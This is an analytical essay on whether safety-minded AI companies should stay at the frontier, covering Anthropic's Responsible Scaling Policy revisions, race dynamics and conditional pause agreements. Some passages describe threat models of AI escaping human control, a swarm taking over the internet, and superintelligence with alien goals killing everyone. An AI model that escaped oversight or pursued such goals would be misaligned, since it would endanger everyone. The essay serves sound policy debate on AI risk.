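Google DeepMind's leaders have mostly talked about benefits. For years Hassabis has described the plan as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. In February 2025, when Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, he and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, added a geopolitical reason, writing that "democracies should lead in AI development". A year later Hassabis and Amodei both suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

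Musk came closest to Altman's original reasoning. When he launched xAI in July 2023, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this didn't seem realistic, so he would try to build it well. He thought a sufficiently curious AI would be safe because it would find humanity too interesting to destroy. Two years later, presenting xAI's model Grok 4, he said AI would probably turn out well. He added that he had more or less made his peace with the possibility that it wouldn't, because he would at least like to be alive to see it happen, a reason that would hold even if his rivals agreed to stop.

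Mark Zuckerberg bases his case for Meta on his fear of centralised control. In a July 2025 letter, he contrasted Meta's plan for personal superintelligence with the plans of others in the industry to use superintelligence to automate all valuable work. He also has a business reason. On a podcast that September, he said that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly was the greater risk.

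Microsoft formed a superintelligence team in November 2025. The team's head, Mustafa Suleyman, rejected talk of a race and said its purpose was to solve practical problems in fields like medicine and clean energy with systems that stay under human control. A month later he told Bloomberg that Microsoft would not keep developing a system that might escape its control. That promise doesn't depend on what rivals do, but he made it in an interview, and Microsoft would decide when it applied.

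Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, told the Chinese news outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that Chinese companies had grown used to letting others invent things while they made money from applications. He wanted China to contribute to the frontier instead of taking a free ride. His motive was national and professional pride, and he hardly mentioned danger. Western disapproval would do little to change that motive, and a Western exit might even make his goal seem easier to reach.

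### Which reasons need a careless rival

Apart from money, pride and curiosity, developers give five main reasons for staying at the frontier. Imagining two changes shows what each reason depends on. In the first, if a company left, whoever replaced it would be exactly as careful. In the second, every other developer in the world would stop frontier development.

| Reason | If successors were just as careful | If everyone else stopped |
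|---|---|---|
| Someone will build it anyway | No reason to stay | No reason to build |
| Safety research needs frontier models | Weak, since successors could do the research | Weak, since existing models could still be studied |
| A leader can set standards and inform governments | Weak, since successors would set similar ones | No reason to build |
| A democracy should lead | Holds if the successor would answer to an authoritarian state | No reason to build |
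| The benefits are large | Weak, since successors would deliver them | Holds |

The claim that someone will build frontier AI anyway can excuse a company for staying, because it implies that leaving would do little good. It gives the company a reason to stay only if the company is better than its replacement. The argument in Altman's email therefore needed both the claim that AI would be built anyway and the claim that someone other than Google should build it.

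The research argument has changed as models have improved. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Slowing down to study them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine" and thought that an extra year or two of alignment work on them could greatly reduce the risk. He was arguing for slowing down, but his point also weakens the research case for training stronger models, since existing models will keep researchers busy for some time. However, later models may have dangers that today's lack.

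The democracy argument applies even if all developers are equally careful, because an authoritarian government could use a perfectly reliable system to entrench itself. But it is a reason for American companies as a group to stay ahead of China's, and does little to show whether any one of them should stay at the frontier. It also leaves some room for delay. In a November essay excerpted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If that is right, all the American companies could stop together for a few months and probably still be ahead.

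Of the reasons developers give for staying at the frontier, only the appeal to AI's benefits would still be an objection to the norm if every developer obeyed it. Amodei connects this reason to the death of his father, from a disease that became curable a few years later. It is also the reason that gives the least support for any particular company staying at the frontier, because a patient benefits from a new drug no matter which developer's model found it.

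In November Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. An airtight treaty to halt development worldwide would remove only the first reason, so it would not satisfy Amodei as things stand. Karnofsky, who works for him, hopes instead for a strict international regime.

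### Anthropic's promise to pause

For more than two years, Anthropic had a policy that came close to promising a unilateral pause. It dropped that commitment for reasons much like the objection that a norm would leave the field to reckless developers. This makes the policy the best-documented case of a careful developer deciding how to respond to reckless ones.

#### The promise and its exceptions

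Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework of its kind, in September 2023. Under the policy, if a model became capable enough to, for example, help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards in place, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic described ASL-2 and the stricter ASL-3 in detail. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had left the higher levels largely undefined and had hoped that governments would be helping by the time it reached them.

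PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording of Anthropic's safety rules, which states that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outpaces Anthropic's ability to follow the safety procedures.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI, describes how Anthropic widened the exception to its restrictions. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen them only in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, when AI would help to stop it. From October 2024 Anthropic could lower its safeguards if any other developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to invest significantly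 in making the case for regulation to the US government.

| Date | Version | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1.0 | Implied promise to pause if safeguards fell behind, with an emergency exception |
| October 2024 | 2.0 | Exception widened to cover competitors without equivalent safeguards |
| March 2025 | 2.1 | New thresholds for weapons and for AI that speeds up AI research |
| May 2025 | 2.2 | Sophisticated insiders left out of the ASL-3 security standard |
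| February 2026 | 3.0 | Promise to pause alone dropped; commitments tied to competitors added |
| April 2026 | 3.1 | Freedom to pause in other circumstances made explicit |
| April and May 2026 | 3.2, 3.3 | More power for an oversight trust; revised weapons threshold |
| July 2026 | 3.4 | Threshold for automated AI research redefined |

Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, the only time the rules required it to move up a level. In the same month it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. According to Anthropic's (2026) list of updates, the standard had previously exempted the company only from protecting against the most sophisticated insiders working for a state, but the new version exempted it from protecting against any sophisticated insider. Anthropic said the main danger came from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, and that theft by a few employees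 added little to it. An outsider could also see this as a company weakening a standard it would soon have to meet.

#### The reason for dropping it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic wrote that the old policy had committed it to keeping its own risks acceptable whatever others did, while society cares about the total risk from all developers. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Companies that had acted responsibly would then no longer be in a position to study safety or benefit the public. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive told *TIME* it made no sense to make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

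Anthropic was preparing for a race in which it would have to choose between pausing and keeping up, but it conceded in the next sentence of the policy that "this situation has not yet arisen".

The warning about pace applies better to a norm that every careful developer follows than to a pause by one company. If Anthropic had paused alone, OpenAI and Google would have been next in line to set the pace, and neither has the weakest protections in the industry. The developers with the worst safety grades are behind the leaders. They would set the pace only if all the companies ahead of them stopped too, or if they caught up during a long pause.

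Anthropic gave further reasons in its announcement. It had expected that a model reaching a threshold would be a clear event that would alarm governments. Instead, its models passed most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low. Slower, better studies hadn't shown that the risk was high either. Federal policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Some future safeguards might also be impossible for a company to implement alone. The think tank RAND had described a standard of security that could withstand attacks by the most capable states. It said that nobody could currently meet that standard and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

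#### The defence

Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, took significant responsibility for the change, having pushed for it for about a year. He repeated that some rivals would see a pause as an opportunity, and also argued that the old promise was damaging Anthropic's safety work.

Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. The policy, as generally understood, would then require the company to protect its models from state-backed thieves, and Karnofsky saw no way to do that in time without pausing, possibly for years. Staff therefore knew that declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could do the company extreme damage with little visible benefit to the public. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models were less capable and safeguards closer to ready. He didn't think this had led Anthropic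 to make unreasonable calls, but he didn't like the position it was in.

The next level's goal was also too remote to motivate anyone. Karnofsky credited the policy with getting Anthropic to make its models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. That target was ambitious but achievable, and meeting it required many departments to cooperate. For the next level, Anthropic had to choose between trying long shots and making gradual improvements while hoping the requirements wouldn't apply soon.

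Some supporters of the old promise hoped that a pause by a leading company would shock governments into acting. Karnofsky thought people would be more likely to accuse Anthropic of crying wolf, because the evidence was so ambiguous. He accepted that pausing alone to sound the alarm might one day be the best option, but he didn't want Anthropic to commit to it in advance. He also doubted that such a policy would make any frontier company slow down significantly on its own.

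The argument about distorted judgement is the strongest of these because it doesn't rely on any claim about rivals. A company that evaluates its own models will be tempted to judge them harmless if any other finding would ruin it. But another remedy is to have someone else evaluate them.

#### The charge of a broken promise

Critics said that Anthropic had made a promise, taken credit for it and withdrawn it when it was about to require a sacrifice. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all such commitments by AI companies worthless. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees saying that the policy would change as the company learned more, but none saying that Anthropic would keep to it only if its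 competitors adopted something similar. The commenter thought the policy itself had read as unconditional.

Karnofsky replied that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He accepted that people could easily have thought the policy was a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

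His account fits the policy from October 2024 on better than it fits the original. The 2023 exception was for a reckless bad actor and an imminent catastrophe, and readers would not have guessed that it covered normal competition. In 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy, as it was entitled to do, without invoking either exception. So the charge is fair as a complaint about what Anthropic led people to expect, but weaker as a claim that it violated the text.

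Williams and Freund at first took a rather negative view of Anthropic dropping its promise to pause, but ended with a more positive one. They worried that Anthropic was now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, since doing so would have drawn far more scrutiny if the promise were still in place. But they had already thought Anthropic unlikely to pause. They thought it could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it openly and added other measures, and they preferred the last. Among those measures, they liked the new Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must explain every three to six months how dangerous its models are, including some that it uses only internally.

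They also identified a change in the policy's starting point. The old policy began with strong safeguards that Anthropic could relax if competitors lagged, while the new one begins with weaker safeguards that Anthropic will strengthen if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. Both formally make Anthropic's behaviour depend on its rivals', but the change matters in practice because the old policy required Anthropic to justify an exception before it could proceed.

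In their sharpest criticism, they accepted Anthropic's reasoning and argued that if acting alone puts any company at too great a disadvantage, Anthropic should be campaigning hard for rules that bind all of them. Its efforts seemed to fall short of that. They also thought Anthropic could easily have promised more on its own, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals.

#### What could still make Anthropic pause

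Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the newest version found, sets two conditions under which the company must delay development and release. Both concern "highly capable" models, which broadly means models that could replace the company's research staff at a competitive cost or that help to double the pace of AI progress.

The first condition is that Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. The second condition is that Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument of that kind. Anthropic must then delay until it is at least as safe as they are. If one competitor adopts a better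 safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises a serious effort to do so, but not necessarily a delay.

Anthropic is therefore bound to stop when it is far ahead and when all its close rivals are demonstrably safe. In a close race against a rival that can't show its models are safe, which is the situation that worries people most, it promises only to "strongly consider" pausing. This gap is deliberate and follows from the reasoning about adverse selection. If Anthropic goes ahead mainly because others pose the risk anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report that makes this case. Anthropic must also publish a comparison with competitors and an account of what it has done to get regulation.

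*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had met its threshold for AI-driven research, based on the models and progress it expected. The day before, it had judged that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The first half of the first condition may therefore now hold, since it covers models that Anthropic is about to develop. The second half almost certainly doesn't, because OpenAI is level with Anthropic.

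On 30 November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had nevertheless postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. It also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before using any new model that advances the frontier to help build more capable ones.

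A unilateral pause of six weeks is short, but Amodei called it "very substantial" in a race where American companies are seldom more than a few months apart, and it would use up half of a three-month lead. It shows that a frontier company can stop for a while without a promise from anyone else, which is some evidence against the claim that unilateral restraint makes no sense. Karnofsky could fairly reply that he had objected to being committed in advance, and that Anthropic chose this delay freely when it judged the disadvantage acceptable. Companies that can choose when to pause will tend to choose pauses that don't seriously harm their competitive position.

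### What the speakers stand to gain

Everyone who gives these reasons has something to lose if the reasons are wrong. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, called Amodei a billionaire and reported that Anthropic's November share offering raised a record $81 billion. Musk and Zuckerberg control companies whose value depends partly on AI, and Karnofsky has his family's stake. Researchers and executives without large shareholdings still have careers and reputations built on being at the frontier.

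None of this shows that the argument is false. The same quantities determine whether a norm would raise the risk, no matter who makes the argument. Amodei could be right even if he would probably defend Anthropic in any case.

A speaker's stake in the outcome does matter for claims that only insiders can check, such as Karnofsky's about how rivals would react to a pause or Amodei's about how rivals respond to his recruits. Such claims deserve some weight, but less than they would if the speaker had nothing at stake.

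The timing of the policy change is harder to interpret than critics suggest. Anthropic gave up its promise as it neared the expensive thresholds. One would expect that timing if the company was protecting its business, but also if Karnofsky is right that the promise had a design flaw, because the flaw would not cause problems until the thresholds were near.

Decisions that go against the speaker's own interests are better evidence. Amodei wrote that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and Mowshowitz judged that it sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice and sometimes doesn't. The recent delay counts in Anthropic's favor, though the company announced it eleven days after its shares began trading, when it had already raised the $81 billion. Altman's 2015 email is unusual because he wrote it before he had an AI company to defend, although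 he was proposing to start one.

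## The case that these reasons feed the race

Critics argue that fear of a worse developer keeps producing new developers. Someone who distrusts the leading company starts a rival, and the next worried founder has one more company to distrust. Some critics add that the people most worried about AI did more than most to speed up its development.

### One distrusted company after another

| Company | Founded | Whom its founders distrusted |
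|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 2010 | Nobody in particular |
| OpenAI | 2015 | Google, which had bought DeepMind |
| Anthropic | 2021 | OpenAI's leadership |
| xAI | 2023 | OpenAI and Google |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | Developers under commercial pressure |

DeepMind fits the pattern worst. Fear of a worse developer did not cause its founding in 2010, because hardly anyone else was trying to build general AI and its founders had no serious rival to fear. One of them, Shane Legg, did tell an interviewer in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century, and people who shared that worry helped the company raise money. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, introduced it to Peter Thiel, its first major investor.

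OpenAI is the best example of this. Altman pitched it to Musk as an alternative to Google, and the same argument won over people who might have objected. Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI but was giving his own views, recalls that MIRI was sceptical of OpenAI early on and said so in private. It was told that supporting Altman and Musk was crucial because Hassabis was untrustworthy. Open Philanthropy later funded OpenAI, a decision Bensinger calls a disaster.

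Anthropic's founders had mixed motives. In her history of OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao reports that several of them complained to board members about Altman's conduct before leaving. She accepts that they disagreed with OpenAI about safety but thinks they also wanted power over how AI developed. They were also in a hurry, since, as one of those who left told her, the cost of training a frontier model would keep rising, so "we're on a clock". Safety was probably still essential to the founding, because much of the early money came from rich people who worried about AI.

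Musk is a weaker example. He had already lost a struggle for control of OpenAI, and he had the money and ambition to start an AI company whether or not he feared other developers.

The fear that a less responsible developer would build frontier AI mattered most at OpenAI and Anthropic, which now have the two strongest public models. This is the best evidence for the critics' argument that such fear intensifies the race.

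Developers can reply that the field would have filled up anyway. Meta, Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai all build large models, and none needed a dangerous rival as a reason to start. But most of these companies began spending heavily only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the founding of earlier labs may have led to their entry. Developers can also point out that newcomers brought better practices, as Anthropic did with the first safety framework. And if nobody had challenged Google, it might have controlled the technology alone, as OpenAI's founders said they feared.

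### Did worried researchers speed up the field?

Remmelt Ellen, who has supported research teams at the AI Safety Camp programme, argues that Anthropic's founders acted as "moderate accelerationists" from the beginning. Ellen acknowledges writing this history as a case against them, and it draws heavily on Hao's book.

In 2017, as part of a safety project, Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and others published a method for training AI systems on human feedback. People compare two examples of a system's behaviour, and the system learns to produce more of what they prefer. Amodei wanted to try this on language models good enough to discuss human values, which meant building bigger ones. He co-led the OpenAI team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), ten times as many as any earlier model of its kind. OpenAI trained it on a supercomputer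 with ten thousand specialised chips, at a time when researchers thought a few dozen were a lot.

In January 2020 Amodei, Jared Kaplan and several other future founders of Anthropic also published the "scaling laws", which showed that language models improve predictably with more data, computing power and parameters. Any company with enough money could now estimate how much spending it would improve its models.

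According to Hao, Amodei planned for OpenAI to scale up as fast as possible but not release the results immediately, then use the lead this gave it to make the models safe. Instead, OpenAI began offering GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020. Amodei's group had built the lead but did not control what the company did with it. The same could happen to any safety team whose employer promises to use a lead to proceed cautiously.

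Ellen's strongest point is that other companies were slow to follow OpenAI. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's research division, wanted to pool its computing power for one giant model, but Google's leaders didn't agree until ChatGPT frightened them. Researchers at Meta asked for similar resources, but their leaders weren't interested. A Chinese AI researcher told Hao that no team in China could have raised a billion dollars for such a project before somebody had shown that it would pay. Ellen guesses that without OpenAI, a product like ChatGPT would have arrived at least a few years later.

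That guess may be too high. Google invented the transformer, the design that all these models use, in 2017. DeepMind announced a model with 280 billion parameters in 2021, and Google announced one with 540 billion in April 2022, both before ChatGPT. But both came after GPT-3, which Hao reports persuaded DeepMind to put more resources into language models. The two models might show that other developers would have built large language models anyway, or that they were copying OpenAI.

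It is also hard to say how much credit or blame belongs to people who worried about safety. Ilya Sutskever and Alec Radford, who did as much as anyone to start the GPT models, came from ordinary AI research. Like Altman, Christiano has defended the early work by arguing that a later start would have led to a more sudden jump. He thinks avoiding that jump was worth more than all the extra safety work that slower progress would have allowed.

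Even if Ellen is right about 2020, replaceability has risen since, as Karnofsky said, because several companies now have the idea, the chips and the staff.

### Who sets the pace now

Anthropic did not originally intend to lead frontier development. In 2023 it wrote that it generally didn't publish work on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, believed it had an explicit policy of not advancing the frontier, though some employees have since described this as its strategy at the time, not a commitment. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which by the company's own account advanced the frontier.

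A company that releases something better than what its rivals have released gives them a reason to hurry, while one that only matches them puts little race pressure on them.

The lead has changed repeatedly on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles by combining many tests into one scale. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161, one point more than OpenAI's best model. According to ProPakistani, a news site, Anthropic had last led with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024. OpenAI then retook the lead with GPT-6 Astra, which scored 169. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record of 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, noted that this was above the earlier trend for models that reason step by step, but cautioned that it was "just one data point". Later that month Hong (2026), in *How good are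 Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, described Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models as the top two on the index.

A company that takes first place, loses it and takes it back within six months is helping to set the pace as well as following. OpenAI is doing the same, and each company gives the other a new score to beat.

More evidence comes from inside Anthropic, where METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 looking at internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

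Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated from this how much Anthropic's research labour must have increased. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) AI progress comes partly from better methods and partly from more computing power. If computing power is growing at its old rate and overall progress has doubled, methods must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally and the supply of experiments doesn't speed up, labour has to rise by the square of that figure, or about four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra puts the increase needed today at around ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report an increase of about twelve times.

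If that is roughly right, a rival that hired Anthropic's researchers would not automatically get their speed, because much of it comes from the models they work with. Anthropic's departure would then slow the field more than you would expect from its headcount. But OpenAI's model is about as strong and might speed up those researchers just as much.

The doubling is uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as about 1.3 to 3 times. Lorica reports that the estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. The 1.4 figure would make sense if part of what METR saw was Anthropic catching up, because a company that is behind can improve faster than the frontier without advancing it.

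Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's reason, which was to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This counts in Anthropic's favour, since it is trying not to speed up its rivals. But it also means that Anthropic thinks it knows things that would help them, and a company that was only following others would be less likely to think that.

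Revenue also affects the pace of the race, because it pays for computing power and shows investors in other companies what they could earn. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. Anthropic's rising share of the total is speeding up growth in the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini. That combined revenue rose 4.7-fold in 2025 and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026.

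Anthropic's best reply is that being in the lead doesn't prove that its leaving would slow the others. Critics would need to show that its rivals change their plans because of what it does. ChatGPT had that effect on Google in 2022, but nobody has produced such a clear case for Anthropic. Its decision to delay pretraining by at least six weeks may be a small test. If OpenAI and Google also slow down, Anthropic was driving them to some extent, and if they don't, it probably wasn't.

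### A respectable company and a disreputable trade

A careful developer's good reputation could also weaken the norm by reducing the stigma of building frontier AI. If thoughtful, well-regarded people build it and appear calm, outsiders may reasonably conclude that it isn't very dangerous. An engineer who would be ashamed to work for a reckless company can also join a respected one with a clear conscience.

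Bensinger makes this argument about Anthropic's public messages. He thinks that building something that endangers everyone is very wrong by default, and that a company could begin to justify it only by raising the loudest possible alarm. He therefore judges Anthropic by its average statement, weighted toward those it promotes most, and finds it too reassuring. Amodei gave his estimate of a 25% chance of catastrophe when someone asked him on stage, and the company's front page has no warning. Amodei described long-term risks to lawmakers as "abstract and distant", though he expected very powerful AI within years.

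Bensinger also complains that Amodei dismissed the possibility of an agreement between the United States and China not to build superintelligence. Governments are less likely to attempt an agreement if the head of the most safety-minded company tells them it is hopeless, so the prediction could be self-fulfilling.

Amodei has since become much more outspoken. On 12 September 2026 he called for the whole industry to slow down and warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm that takes over the entire internet. ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) reports that he also asked democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Altman quickly committed OpenAI to one of Amodei's proposals, letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right". A campaigner from outside the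 industry would be unlikely to get the same response in a day. However, letting evaluators in is a much smaller concession than slowing down.

So a good reputation makes both the warnings and the work more acceptable. Bensinger's evidence is his own reading of what Anthropic says, and it can't show which effect is larger. But the invented numbers from the earlier comparison of careful and careless developers can show how large the harm to the norm would have to be to outweigh the benefit.

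Suppose the chance of a rule that binds everyone is 10% if careful developers stay. As before, such a rule would cut the risk of catastrophe to 0.04, and without it the risk is 0.14 if they stay and 0.20 if they leave. The overall risk if they stay is 0.1 × 0.04 + 0.9 × 0.14 = 0.13. For leaving to be no riskier, it would have to raise the chance of a binding rule from 10% to about 44%, which is a large effect to expect from even a famous resignation. If careful developers are only slightly safer than careless ones, so that the risk without a rule is 0.18 if they stay, the chance would need to rise only to about 21%. The legitimacy argument is therefore weak for people who think that careful developers are much safer, and quite strong for people who doubt it.

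### If nobody can control it

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt more than almost anyone that it matters who builds superintelligence. In their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that it would kill everyone regardless of who built it.

Clara Collier summarizes the book's argument in *More Was Possible*, her critical review. AI that is better than people at AI research will improve itself, and each version will be better at this than the last, until one system surpasses all of humanity. Engineers grow such systems through training and can't write in the goals they want, so the system will end up with strange goals of its own. Keeping people alive is unlikely to be the best way to achieve them. Humanity gets only one real attempt, because nobody will be left to learn from a failure. A careful developer may feel worse about the danger than a careless one, but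 has no method for avoiding it.

This makes the difference between developers almost irrelevant. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 93% if a careful developer is first and 95% if a careless one is, and careful developers have a 60% chance of being first. If they left the field, the overall risk would rise from 93.8% to 95%. Careless developers could cancel out that increase by lowering their own risk from 95% to 93.8%. On these numbers, a norm would leave the field to reckless developers, as the objection says, but would raise the risk only slightly.

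On the same view, one company's departure would not help much, since somebody else would build the fatal system a little later. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want to stop everyone. They would make it illegal to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. A frontier model needs tens of thousands.

Collier also worries about superintelligence, but thinks Yudkowsky and Soares's certainty depends on AI jumping suddenly from below human ability to far above it. She argues that only such a jump would prevent researchers from learning anything about dangerous systems by studying today's. If progress is continuous, even if it is fast, they will have more than one chance to make AI safe. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but it has spent years there. He told Collier that his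 arguments don't depend on a sudden jump, but she disagrees.

Her review appeared before METR's findings, which give some support to both sides. AI is now speeding up AI research, as Yudkowsky long predicted, and Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But so far the speedup has come through a series of models that people could test as they appeared. Researchers are getting the repeated chances that Collier expected, though they may not have enough time to use them.

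Anthropic has never ruled out that Yudkowsky and Soares are right. In 2023 it wrote that if safety turned out to be unachievable, its job would be to collect the evidence and "sound the alarm", and that it should act as if this might be the case until it had good evidence otherwise. Critics complain that it has not specified which findings would persuade it. In July 2025 Amodei said he saw "absolutely no evidence" that people would be unable to control the technology. If Anthropic is waiting for proof of danger, it has reversed its 2023 position, which required good evidence that safety was achievable.

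### When "someone else will" is true

The claim that someone else will do it anyway could excuse selling weapons to a dictator or burgling a house with an open door. But the claim is sometimes true, and careful developers need to know when it is.

The claim that somebody else would build a model anyway is sound if another developer is able and willing to build it soon, and would be even without the speaker's help. Anthropic could fairly have made this claim about Claude Fable 5.2, because OpenAI would have had a model about as strong within the month even if Anthropic had kept its own back. OpenAI could not fairly have made it about GPT-3 in 2020, because the other companies that could afford such a model were not prepared to pay for one. Somebody would probably have built one eventually, but perhaps not for several years, and people who want more safety research are asking for that kind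 of delay.

A company can also make the claim true by acting on it. OpenAI's success brought money and competitors into the field, and Anthropic can now cite those competitors as a reason to continue. Even if the claim is correct today, it can't justify the earlier decisions that made it correct.

Sincerity is harder to judge. A company that builds frontier AI only because others will should be reluctant to get ahead of them and should welcome laws that slow everybody down. Anthropic's record is mixed. It held back the first Claude in 2022 and supported California's SB 53, a law on AI safety disclosures. But its models have also set records, and in 2025 its policy chief, Jack Clark, criticised New York's RAISE Act, saying among other things that 72 hours was too short for reporting safety incidents. The bill's sponsor called parts of his criticism misleading.

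Some people think that even when the claim is true, it doesn't settle whether someone should take part. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons. A colleague can get him a job developing them, and if George refuses, a keener chemist will take it and work faster. Williams thought that judging only by consequences means telling George to accept, and overlooks George's special responsibility for what he himself does. Joe Benton, who left an Anthropic safety team in 2026, described a similar choice. ABC News quotes him as saying that many safety researchers feel their companies must either stop and let "less conscientious people take their place" or risk taking part in enormous harm.

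Developers can answer with the example of nuclear weapons. Many people wish no country had them but don't want their own country to disarm alone. The comparison is limited, because a country can deter an attack with bombs it never uses, whereas a company might cause a catastrophe just by building and testing a system it can't control.

The claim that leaving would make little difference can also be true of each company alone but false of them as a group. Suppose three companies are level at the frontier and the rest are two years behind. If one of the three left, the other two would carry on and the world might gain a month, so each could honestly make the claim. But if all three left together, the world would gain about two years. Their separate estimates would account for only three months of that, and no single company would feel responsible for the other 21. The companies can fairly reply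 that none of them can make the other two leave.

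## The view that only rules binding everyone will work

A government could make all three companies stop together, and a contract between them might too. Many people who worry about adverse selection want disgrace combined with one of these measures, because disgrace alone moves only those who mind it. Some of them want superintelligence stopped altogether, so the worry isn't just an excuse for companies to carry on. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a treaty proposal from MIRI, that "if only cautious actors stop, other parties will continue the march toward superintelligence".

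### Promising to stop if the others do

The campaign group Stop the AI Race wants the head of every major lab to promise publicly to pause frontier development if every other major lab credibly does the same. The novelist Robin Sloan joined its march from OpenAI's San Francisco office to Anthropic's because, unusually for a protest, it had a clear objective that the companies could conceivably meet.

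Take three developers, A, B and C, who are level at the frontier and who each promise to stop if the other two do.

1. Each would rather that all three stopped than that all three raced, but its worst outcome is to stop while the others race.
2. A loosely worded promise changes nothing. While all three are training, nobody's promise has come due, and each can wait forever for the other two.
3. They therefore need a shared trigger. All three sign a text under which they stop on 1 March if it carries three signatures by 1 February. Inspectors watch the data centres, and if one developer restarts, the others may too.
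4. Signing is now safe. If B or C refuses, A carries on as before and has lost nothing. If both sign, A's signature gets it an outcome it prefers to a race.

This works even if A would most like to race while B and C stop. B and C won't stop unless A signs, so A could get that outcome only by signing and then cheating, which is why the inspectors matter. And since no careful developer ever stops alone, the promise can't put a careless one in the lead.

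Now suppose C would rather race than stop, as Karnofsky thinks several real developers would. C can openly refuse to sign, with no need to cheat. The condition then fails, and A and B keep training without breaking any commitment, just as if all three had refused. This outcome becomes more likely as the number of parties grows. If each developer independently has a 90% chance of signing, three will all sign about 73% of the time, but the nine companies in the AI Safety Index would all sign only about 39% of the time.

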